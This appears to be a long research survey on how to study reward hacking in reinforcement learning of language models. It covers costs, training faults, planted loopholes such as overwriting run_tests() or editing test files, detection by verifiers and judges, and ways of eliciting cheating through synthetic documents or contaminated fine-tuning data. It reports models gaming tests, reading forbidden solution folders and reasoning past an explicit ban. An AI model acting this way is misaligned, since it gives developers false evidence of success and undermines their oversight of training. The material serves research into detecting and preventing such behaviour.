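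A moderate delay usually does little harm to learning, but it makes it harder to tell when a behaviour began. Chen and colleagues allowed rollouts to be up to 16 steps out of date, so a cheat that the trainer processed at step 100 could have come from the model at step 84. That is a large error when a cheat spreads through a run in about 20 steps, as in some small experiments. Researchers can avoid it by saving checkpoints and generating fresh rollouts from each one.

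Tasks with files add another complication. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the slime library paused unfinished rollouts and resumed them after a weight update, in a sandbox that still held the older model's half-finished edits. If the older model had changed a test file, the newer one would continue with the changed file and receive the reward for the change. GRPO would then credit the newer model's part of the rollout as well.

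Asynchronous training can also favour short rollouts. In a run with Qwen3-235B, the software started more rollouts than it needed and discarded about 60% of them because they were unfinished when the batch filled. A model can often overwrite a test much faster than it can solve the problem, so this practice could give cheating rollouts an advantage unrelated to the verifier.

### What a study costs

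Wong's project is a useful starting point because she published her settings and her costs. Each run had 200 steps. At each step, the software generated 16 rollouts for each of 16 programming problems, so a full run produced 51,200 rollouts. A run took about 3 hours on four H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU with more memory, or about 54 seconds per step. Some of her runs also stored the model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text) on a fifth GPU. These runs took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60 each.

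Wong used five GPUs for 3.5 hours (17.5 GPU-hours) and paid about $3.43 per GPU-hour. At that price, a run without stored activations costs about $41. The model typically found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, so a group that stopped at step 50 to save money would have seen almost no cheating.

A proper comparison needs many such runs. For example, testing ten conditions, such as different penalties, prompts and controls, with three random seeds each takes 30 runs and about 1.5 million rollouts. This costs about $1,230 without stored activations and $1,800 with them. On a single set of GPUs, the runs with stored activations would take 105 hours.

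The actual bill was much higher. Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, lists $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for a commercial model that Wong used as a judge, $7,909 in total. The rental money would cover about 117 runs at $60 each. Wong compared many kinds of monitor and prompt. A project like hers also needs trial runs to find settings that work, so a group that budgets only for the runs it expects to publish will probably run out of money.

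| Model | One run | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 100 steps, batch of 128 | Hosted service, 30 minutes | $0.64 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 150 steps of 8 rollouts | Apple laptop, 75 minutes; or one T4 GPU, 3.5 hours | No rental |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 200 steps of 256 rollouts | Four H200s, 3 hours | $41 |
| GLM-5, trillion-parameter class | 200 steps of 256 rollouts | 28 machines with H200s, up to 17 hours | Up to $12,800 |

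The first row comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), in which the company that makes prime-rl secretly rewarded a small model for using particular words. The second comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a study run on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory and repeated on four free accounts at Kaggle, a data science website. The model was compressed to 4 bits per weight and wrote at most 220 tokens per answer. Each run had only 1,200 rollouts, about a fortieth of Wong's. The flawed verifier did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied a great deal between setups. Small experiments like these are a good way to find out whether an effect exists, but they give poor estimates of its size.

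The last row is calculated from Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, which reports steps of under five minutes for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The calculation assumes eight GPUs per machine and the price Wong paid. For the same number of rollouts, a run costs up to about 300 times as much as hers, partly because GLM-5 is much larger and its software engineering tasks can fill 131,000 tokens. Thirty runs would cost up to about $380,000.

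Other published runs with models above 100 billion parameters used very different amounts of hardware. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, on up to 512 H200s, which would cost about $1,750 an hour at Wong's price. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 in separate runs on 256 H200s each, and used only 96 for another Qwen3-235B run. In the two 256-GPU runs, the trainer spent 30% of its time waiting with Qwen3-235B and 74% with GLM-5, even though training was asynchronous. In the GLM-5 run, every rollout passed on 55% of the problems, so the model learned nothing from those problems.

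Between these extremes, *PRIME-RL* reports training a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 24 H200s. A well-funded university group can afford one such run but may not be able to repeat it for every condition and seed.

Hosted services have made training even easier for groups without engineers. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker runs the GPUs and lets researchers control training from an ordinary computer. Chen and colleagues found it more cost-efficient than running their own hardware. But Tinker supports only LoRA, and researchers have to write the reinforcement learning loop and most of the record-keeping code. Prime Intellect has offered free runs on Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to people who publish a reward-hacking environment.

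Shared formats for environments also save work. According to von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026), TRL now supports OpenEnv, Meta's open framework for defining and running environments. A group that can't afford to train a large model can build a task that allows cheating in such a format and let a better-funded group run it.

### Faults that look like findings

A mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer is hard to notice. Both are supposed to use the same model, but they compute token probabilities with different code and often with different numerical precision. Chen and colleagues say it is common to generate with 8-bit numbers and train with 16-bit ones. On vLLM's *RL Integration* forum page, users have started threads about differences between vLLM's probabilities and Hugging Face's, and about training that got worse with one version of vLLM.

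The mismatch matters because GRPO's clipping depends on the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer, with identical weights, calculates 0.0125. If the software compares these two numbers, the ratio is 1.25 before any learning has taken place. This exceeds the usual upper limit of 1.2, so training on a successful rollout does not reinforce that token. A model might therefore fail to learn a rare cheat, and the researchers might mistake this for a resistance to cheating. Some software avoids the false ratio by recalculating the first probability in the trainer, but the rollouts still come from a slightly different model. The UK institute recorded these ratios throughout its runs, which is an easy way to notice the problem.

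Training can also collapse, leaving the model writing random or repetitive text. A collapsed model usually earns little reward, but it can still appear misaligned on a later test. The institute found that some misalignment tests developed for Anthropic's Claude counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misaligned, so it rewrote the grading instructions to exclude them. In some of its longer runs, the reward fell almost to zero, and then the model learned to hack again. The institute could not explain why and did not rule out a fault in the training.

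Small changes in the settings can decide whether a run collapses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* first used a learning rate of 0.00001, groups of four rollouts and no limit on gradient size. With a verifier that made random errors, the true reward fell to 0.083. With half the learning rate, groups of eight and a limit on gradient size, the true reward ended at 0.678 with the same verifier. Someone who had tried only the first settings would have concluded that a noisy verifier ruins the model. Even with an error-free verifier, the reward fell to 0.401 on one seed under the first settings, so a control run needs several seeds too.

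The same authors ran into three faults that produced no error message:

- A ready-made GRPO library for Apple computers saved checkpoints identical to the starting model, byte for byte. It had trained nothing.
- One run loaded an adapter made for Microsoft's Phi model into Qwen, because two files had the same name.
- One run ended without a final checkpoint, because the software saved only after an update and had skipped 137 of 150 updates.

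The first of these could easily have led to a paper reporting that the model never learned to cheat. The authors now check after the first step that the gradient is not zero and that at least one weight has changed. They also stop a run if all the model's answers in a group are the same.

Sandbox failures can distort the rewards as well. When a sandbox failed during a paused rollout, Chen and colleagues could not resume the attempt, so they scored it as a wrong answer. If honest solutions take longer than cheats, they are more exposed to such failures, which pushes the model towards cheating. Researchers can check for this by counting failed sandboxes separately from failed tests.

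Outsiders can look for many of these faults only if they have the training code. The UK institute released its environments, data, settings and evaluation code, but not its training code, which depends on internal systems. It provides instructions for repeating the work with standard TRL and expects this to be easy. But standard TRL lacks the institute's changes, including training on rollouts that are one step out of date. A different result could therefore come from chance, a difference in the software or a mistake in the original. Wong released her full training code with its fixed copy of verl. One outside user, Michael Clark, writes on Manifund that it replicates, though he gives no figures.

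## Building tasks that can be cheated and counting the cheats

Researchers who want to watch a model learn to cheat need tasks whose verifier has a known weakness, so that they can count how often the model exploits it. The true reward must also be easy to compute, as it is in the Countdown-Code puzzle. The leading laboratories' coding environments have loopholes, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that judging whether a large code change does its job is expensive and partly subjective.

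### Loopholes that resemble real mistakes

The loophole should also be one that a developer could leave by accident, or the results will reveal little about ordinary training. In Wong's environment, which *Steering RL Training* describes, the model solves a programming problem, and the prompt names `run_tests()` as the function that will evaluate the solution. The developer's small mistake is to define the tests in setup code that runs before the model's answer. In Python, a later definition silently replaces an earlier one with the same name, so if the model writes its own `run_tests()`, that function grades its answer. Many real tasks also name the functions or files that decide the result.

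Countdown-Code relies on a different mistake, giving the model write access to the test file. Khalifa and colleagues chose this mistake because laboratories had documented the same pattern in their own training systems.

Researchers who plant a loophole know where to look for cheating and can close it for a comparison run. But they decide how easy the loophole is to find, so the measured rate is weak evidence of how often a model would cheat elsewhere. A loophole that a developer left by accident is realistic, but researchers usually learn of it only after a model has used it, and they count only the cheats that someone recognised.

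SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real bugs in existing software, is a well-known example of a benchmark that accidentally allowed cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that users caught agents searching the git history (the record of changes to the code) for information about the code's future state. An agent that finds the later fix there can copy it.

### Three ways to detect a cheat automatically

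*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a test set of about 750 coding problems. It covers 26 types of exploit, each with its own exploitable verifier, and also includes a secure verifier. An answer that passes the exploitable verifier but fails the secure one is a suspected hack. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier runs the model's code on some inputs and then computes the expected output from the same inputs, which the code may have changed. For example, code that should count the primes in a list could empty the list and return 0. The verifier would then count the primes in the empty list and also get 0.

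With so many exploits, researchers can train on some and test on others. EleutherAI trained on 13 types and held out another 13 for evaluation, to find out whether a model had learned particular tricks or a broader tendency to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, held out whole environments with a different structure from those used in training.

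Countdown-Code needs no second set of tests, because the evaluator can check the expression against the original numbers and target. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited one of the files, so comparing the files before and after also catches the cheat reliably. In exchange, the environment covers only a narrow range of behaviour. As Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge, the cheats are overt and take a single turn, so researchers can't use the environment to learn whether a model would disguise a cheat or spread it over many steps.

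A third design adds loopholes to existing tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) wraps TextArena, a collection of text games, in a simulated file system. Every action passes through this wrapper, which flags any use of a planted loophole. Roth, Samanta and colleagues tested 12 finished models on 21 games.

| Planted hack | What raises the flag | Average rate | Range across models |
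|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden file with the solution | Reading it | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's visible source code | Exploiting it | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that feeds text to the opponent | Writing to it | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

How often a model uses one hack is a poor guide to how often it uses another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden solution in 1.8% of trials but exploited the bug in 36%. Each trial consisted of three games in a row and counted as hacked if the model cheated in any of them, so these are not per-game rates. If a model cheated independently in 10% of games, 27% of its trials would count as hacked. But in a separate experiment with longer trials, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so there is no simple way to convert per-trial rates to per-game rates.

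Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called `admin`, and a monitoring program recorded every access to those files. With no added instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning to avoid vulnerabilities, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. Gemini still read the folder in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

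The study comprised 2,225 runs and cost about $2,500, and its conversion script works on any task in the same format, so a small group could adapt the method. Roth and colleagues call their measure sound but not complete, because every flag records a real access to the files but the monitor misses cheating by any other route. They also tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on 78–100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A single benchmark therefore can't establish how prone a model is to cheating in general.

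### How counts go wrong

The `admin` monitor shows that a model opened a file, but not that it knew the file was off limits. According to Roth and colleagues, a README in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the task without them. Under an explicit ban on reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 had already run the solution script when it reasoned that the ban did not cover running it. These cases all count as hacks, although they suggest different things about the model.

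Other environments have the same ambiguity. EleutherAI disguises djinn's hints as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model that inserts the required comment may believe it is following the specification. In Wong's environment, a model could read the mention of `run_tests()` as a request to write that function. If it writes reasonable tests there, it has probably misunderstood the task. A function that only reports success is much stronger evidence of cheating.

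Weak tests also cause honest mistakes to be counted as hacks. In an EleutherAI training run, many apparent hacks were honest but buggy answers that the exploitable verifier had failed to reject. Weak models are especially likely to produce such answers. Qwen 3 4B often wrote honest code that failed on unusual inputs, which gave it a high success rate on the inadequate test coverage exploit. If a model writes fewer bugs as it trains, a count based on the two verifiers could even fall while deliberate cheating increases.

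Researchers can look for these gaps before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its latest models, describes a procedure in which a coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent examines the answers, the tests, the reference solution and the full logs, and judges whether each answer is correct. The tests may be incomplete if they passed an answer that the auditor considers wrong, or too strict if they failed one that it considers correct.

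Searching the model's reasoning for suspicious words takes less effort, but it can flag honest reasoning and miss cheating. In one terminal task, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to "avoid exploiting environment quirks or leaked labels", and a search for "exploit" would count this refusal as a hack. When Gemini found a reference solution, it wrote, "I can leverage this fully provided implementation", which contains none of the words such a search would obviously include.

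A language model used as a judge can take context into account, but it makes mistakes of its own. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to look for cheating on ordinary programming problems, where a solution might copy answers from the visible tests. They compared its verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Their values ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Suppose the judge and the human each flag 20 of 100 solutions. Chance agreement is then 68%, and a kappa of 0.60 means that they disagree about roughly 13 solutions. That may be acceptable when cheating is common, but it is a serious problem early in a run, when real hacks are rare and false alarms can outnumber them.

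Khalifa and colleagues calculate the hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, since a model that passes nothing would otherwise have a rate of zero. But if a model first passes 10 problems, 4 by cheating, and later passes 80, 8 by cheating, its hacking rate falls from 40% to 10% even though the number of hacks has doubled. Researchers should therefore report both the rate and the number of hacks.

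### Sorting rollouts into four groups

Recording whether each answer is correct separately from whether the model attempted a hack prevents several of these errors.

| | Hack attempted | No hack attempted |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Solved the task but also tampered with the grading | Honest solution |
| **Wrong answer** | Successful hack if it passes, failed hack if not | Honest failure, which weak tests may still pass |

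Suppose that, of 100 rollouts, 40 are honest solutions and 20 are correct but include tampering. In another 25, the model gets the answer wrong and attempts a hack, and 22 of those hacks succeed. The remaining 15 are honest but wrong, and 5 of them pass because the tests are weak. The model therefore attempts a hack in 45% of rollouts and succeeds without solving the task in 22%. A researcher who counts every wrong answer that passed gets 27%, or 31% after dividing by only the 87 rollouts that passed.

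Khalifa and colleagues' definition of a hack excludes the 20 correct answers that involved tampering, although GRPO reinforces that tampering too. To count these cases, researchers need a detector that does not depend on the result, such as one that compares the test files before and after the rollout.

### Control runs

Researchers should first compare the trained model with the starting model, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both, because sampling settings can change the cheating rate considerably. One model trained by Khalifa and colleagues cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at random in the usual way.

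Researchers can close the loophole for the control run by taking the reward from the secure verifier in djinn, or by restoring the original files before the tests run in Countdown-Code. But if the model rarely solves the tasks honestly, most groups in the control run contain only failures, so the control model stays close to its starting point. The two models then differ in the amount they learned as well as the behavior they learned. Using tasks that the model can sometimes solve honestly reduces this problem.

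Rewording the prompt can reveal whether a model misunderstood it. If the model in Wong's environment stops writing `run_tests()` once the prompt explains that the environment supplies the function, it may have misread the original prompt. For TextArena, Roth and colleagues wrote three versions of each type of instruction. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning had little effect overall, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this pressure.

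Researchers also need enough repetitions. Many of the TextArena comparisons used ten trials for each combination of model, game and instruction. If a model never cheats in ten independent trials, its true cheating rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). More trials narrow this range for one checkpoint, but only new training runs with different random seeds can show whether training would lead a model to the same loophole again.

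Adding tasks can be more useful than repeating the same ones, because cheating tends to concentrate in a few tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 500 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench and flagged 24 as hacks, all from 10 of the 89 tasks. Researchers using a training set without such tasks might have concluded that the model never cheats.

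### Accidental leaks in published environments

Many training environments use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so designers have to hide the fixes from the model. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, reports that models took fixes from git history during early training and evaluation. They also copied working code from leftover build folders and from a second copy of the source code. The researchers removed all of these sources and isolated the test files.

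Xiaomi found that some of its models installed a newer version of the program they were supposed to repair and read the fix there, while others downloaded the corrected code or looked up the original bug report. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro from existing sources. An AI auditor produced that figure, but the model's score also fell sharply when Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, which supports the finding.

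Removing leaked answers from an environment does not stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly all of them still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the git history, then git's internal storage, then the rest of the file system. Gui concludes that they learned this in training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but tests of finished models can't establish it. A better test would train two copies of one model, one in environments with leaks and one in environments without, and then compare them in a sealed environment.

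Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks with MiMo-V2.6, about 3,000 of them in software engineering. In November, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) wrote in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the released environments had leaks in their git logs. Their post, which proposes an auditing group for Chinese laboratories, gives no method or count for this figure. Its source is probably an article on MiMo by the evaluation company Vals AI, which they link to just before citing the figure.

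As worded, the claim is almost certainly too broad. Two thirds of 7,000 is about 4,700, more than all the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks combined, and the rest of the set consists of office work and web development. If the figure refers only to the software engineering tasks, about 2,000 of them leak. Even that smaller number conflicts with Xiaomi's account. *MiMo-V2.6* states that the company removed later commits (saved changes) from every coding task, then had a "hack agent" search for remaining exploits until it found none. The cleaning may have failed, or the released copies may differ from those Xiaomi trained on. The two-thirds figure is therefore worth checking before using the tasks, but it doesn't measure how often MiMo cheated in training.

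Anyone who downloads the set can check it by listing the commits in each repository with `git log --all` and looking for any made after the task's starting point. Git can keep a deleted commit in its internal storage, where some of the models in Gui's study looked, so an empty result doesn't prove that the later commits are gone. Researchers who skip this check and train on the tasks with a planted loophole may also reward the use of an accidental one, and their detector would count those rollouts as honest solutions.

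## Getting cheating to appear without asking for it

A planted loophole is useless to a study if the model never exploits it, because reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that has appeared in some rollout. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling the model about the loophole, but then they learn less about whether training alone would have led to cheating.

### How often a model tries the cheat

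Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted to cheat in only 0.09% of its rollouts in *Steering RL Training*, the project in which Wong let the model overwrite the function `run_tests()`. If attempts are independent, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{16}\approx 0.014$$

or 1.4%. Each training step has 16 groups, or 256 rollouts, and so contains 0.23 attempts on average, about one every four steps. At that rate, the model would make only about 18 attempts in its first 80 steps, out of 20,480 rollouts.

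GRPO can still amplify such a rare attempt. In a group of 16 rollouts, if the cheating rollout is the only one to earn the reward, its advantage is about 3.9, the highest possible. If the model solves the problem honestly half the time, about eight other rollouts also earn the reward, and the cheating rollout's advantage is only about 0.9.

The 0.09% includes attempted hacks that fail the tests, so it overstates how often GRPO can reinforce a hack. But a check before training could easily miss behaviour this rare. If a model never cheats in 1,000 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), more than three times the starting rate of Wong's model.

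Prime Intellect tested how a behavior's frequency before training affects how quickly it becomes common. It rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but never prevents it. All its starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from samples of 640 stories, in which case "Tuesday" appeared in only one. A word is also much easier to produce by chance than a cheat that takes several deliberate steps.

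The grader matters too, because it may not accept every attempt. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewarded attempts to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the loophole, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the probability that the grader accepts such an answer.

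Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used other language models as graders. Some graders were easy to fool, and one accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems. But the model almost never gave such answers before this training (19 times in 174,760 responses), and three control runs showed no cheating within 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by 14 kinds of junk answer at different frequencies.

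Cheating then took hold in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first junk answer to spread was the one with the highest exposure, while the answer the grader accepted most often spread first in only six. A group that audits its grader before training can therefore still misjudge which flaw the model will exploit, unless it also samples the model.

In those runs, no junk answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Wong's model started with an exposure of at most 0.23 and still found the loophole, so 1.92 is not a general threshold. The two projects differed in many ways. For example, Wong's learning rate was 70 times higher, though she trained an adapter, which usually needs a higher rate.

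### A small model that found the loophole by itself

Wong wanted cheating to emerge as it had in the leading laboratories' training, without instructions to cheat or examples of cheating. She also wanted to avoid a weakness of earlier studies, which had given models wrong tests or hinted at wrong answers. Those models faced conflicting instructions, and following a wrong test may not be cheating. In her environment, a correct solution always earns the reward.

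The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Wong removed the ones that Qwen3-4B already solved every time, which left 992 for training. The model succeeded in about 20% of its attempts at these. She found that the problems had to be fairly hard for cheating to appear within a reasonable number of steps.

In every run without a countermeasure, hacks began to outnumber correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. The model eventually overwrote the function in nearly all rollouts, even when its solution was correct. In some runs it later gave fewer correct solutions and relied only on the overwritten function.

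Wong then tested the trained models on new problems. They hacked in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the function. The original model and a model trained with the loophole closed both hacked in about 0% of answers. The second control rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning on coding problems produces hacking even when hacking earns no reward.

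It is harder to rule out that the model misunderstood the prompt and thought it was supposed to write `run_tests()`. Wong points out that a confused model would have written the function before training as well. This is good evidence about the original model, but training could also have strengthened a rare misreading because it earned the reward. Three further observations help:

- At test time, Wong replaced `run_tests` with one of ten similar names, such as `verify_answer`, and the model overwrote those functions too. It had not merely memorised a name.
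- Many of the model's functions could not have tested anything. Some returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's own wrong solution.
- In one variation, the prompt stated that writing a function with this name would overwrite the real tests. The model still learned to hack.

Another variation explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails. Hacking still emerged, but at a rate of only about 21%. The clearer wording may have removed some real confusion, or the lower rate may be due to chance variation between runs. Wong ran each variation only once, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

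### Qwen models that hardly learned to cheat

EleutherAI had much less success with its djinn environment, even though every problem included a hint about the exploit. It trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, tried both single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Hacking became common only when the prompt asked the models to look for hacks, which EleutherAI considered too unlike ordinary training.

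The group then used supervised fine-tuning to train four models on 371 examples of exploits, and tested them on djinn's held-out types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of them. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this weaker tendency to cheat unasked explains why Qwen learned to hack so slowly under reinforcement learning.

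EleutherAI therefore planned to train gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, but it used supervised fine-tuning again in a follow-up study, partly because it could not get its reinforcement learning software to work with the model. Its prediction that the two families would differ under reinforcement learning is still untested in djinn. Elsewhere, Yudelson and Ivanov found that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

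The follow-up suggests how a model first comes across a cheat. EleutherAI saved checkpoints as gpt-oss-20b learned from examples of exploits, then tested each checkpoint on new types of exploit. The first checkpoint succeeded twice in about 10,000 attempts. An early checkpoint produced 56 successful exploits, and 62.5% of their reasoning traces contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". A later checkpoint produced 192, and 16.7% of their traces lacked such words. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as apparently accidental. If reinforcement learning works the same way, a model may first earn a reward for a cheat it did not plan, and start to plan such cheats only after they have become common.

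### Cheats copied from a teacher model

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. They first trained eight instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning alone on the Countdown puzzles, where the model can edit both the problem and its test. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic and did not converge on cheating, even though the prompt showed them the test file.

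The team then prepared the six honest models in a way that many developers do. It collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. These included roughly 190 cheats, about 1.2% of the data, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.

After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and cheating rates peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the team removed the cheats from the data and repeated the whole process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero, so the change came from the cheats in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

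Cheating stayed low in some models, near zero in Llama3.1-8B and below 20% in Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama3.2-3B's cheating rate now reached about 80% at all three proportions, though it took longer at 5%, so its low rate in the earlier experiment was not a fixed property of the model. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, about half as many as the larger dataset, so the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number.

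The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, never edited that file and instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a particular way to cheat. But the models also differ in size, so a fairer comparison would train the same model both ways.

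Reinforcement learning made cheating more common on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an AI judge flagged 3% of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions as cheats after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on Countdown. The most common cheat was copying answers from the visible tests, a method the model had not learned from the Countdown puzzles.

### Telling the model about the exploit

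Researchers who don't want to wait for a model to discover an exploit by chance can describe it to the model, most simply with a hint in the prompt. Hints range from djinn's disguised error messages, which leave the model to work out the exploit, to a plain request to cheat. They require no extra training, but a model that acts on one may only be following the user's apparent wishes.

Prompts can also have unexpected effects on when cheating takes off. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" and varied the system message. With no message, cheating took off at step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When the message told the model not to write about metals, cheating took off at step 41, perhaps because the message made related words more likely. When the message permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, cheating took off at step 51. With the same permission,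 cheating did not take off within 100 steps in the 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect gives one figure per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The other way is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers train the model on invented articles that describe the exploits. The model learns about the exploits as it would learn any other fact, so the prompts used in reinforcement learning can remain neutral. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about hacks through invented documents or the prompt, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where it learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also tried both methods when they repeated the work with open models.

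SDF also helped EleutherAI get the cheating it had been looking for in Qwen. In August 2026 EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a model organism (a model deliberately given a fault so researchers can study it). It trained Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 of the UK AI Security Institute's documents on reward hacking and nearly 3,000 of its own on djinn's exploits. It then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations to restore its ability to chat and write code.

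Before any reinforcement learning, EleutherAI described the weak verifier to the SDF-trained model and asked it to hack. The model succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. It mostly used the same three types of exploit as the original, not the more elaborate ones in the SDF documents.

Under GRPO, this model began cheating almost constantly within tens of steps when those three types of exploit were common in the training problems, but not when they were rare. SDF also lowered the model's honest success rate from 15.3% to 7.9%, which may have contributed because a successful cheat was then compared with fewer honest successes in its group. To separate this effect from that of the documents' content, researchers could train another model on documents unrelated to hacking and check that its coding ability falls by a similar amount.

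The table ranks the approaches by how much they leave for the model to discover, starting with the most.

| Approach | What the model already has | What it still has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a neutral prompt | At most the name of a test function or a view of the test file | That it can change the grading, and that this pays |
| SDF | General knowledge of exploits | Which tasks allow them, and that they pay |
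| A few cheats in the fine-tuning data | Examples of the cheat on the same kind of task | That cheating earns the reward more often than honest work |
| Description of the exploit in the prompt | A reminder in every rollout | That using it pays |
| Request to cheat | An instruction, sometimes with a description | How to carry it out |

The order is approximate because a heavily disguised hint can leave the model more to discover than a detailed invented article does. Only the first approach directly tests whether reinforcement learning can produce cheating in a model that nobody has prepared to cheat. The others are better suited to studying what happens once a model cheats.

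### Why the results differ

EleutherAI's explanation, that Qwen models are slow to pick up a general habit of hacking, can't be complete. Wong's model was also a Qwen 3. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Qwen3-8B, which had barely learned to hack in djinn, reached a hacking rate of 75.2% in another coding environment when the researchers did not intervene, and Qwen3-4B reached 79.0%.

A more likely cause is the variety of exploits in djinn. In Wong's environment, one trick works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the others. Each djinn exploit works only against its own verifier, so reinforcing one helps with other problems only if the model generalises from it. The later result with Qwen3-8B supports this explanation, since cheating took over only when the training problems concentrated on exploits the model already tended to use.

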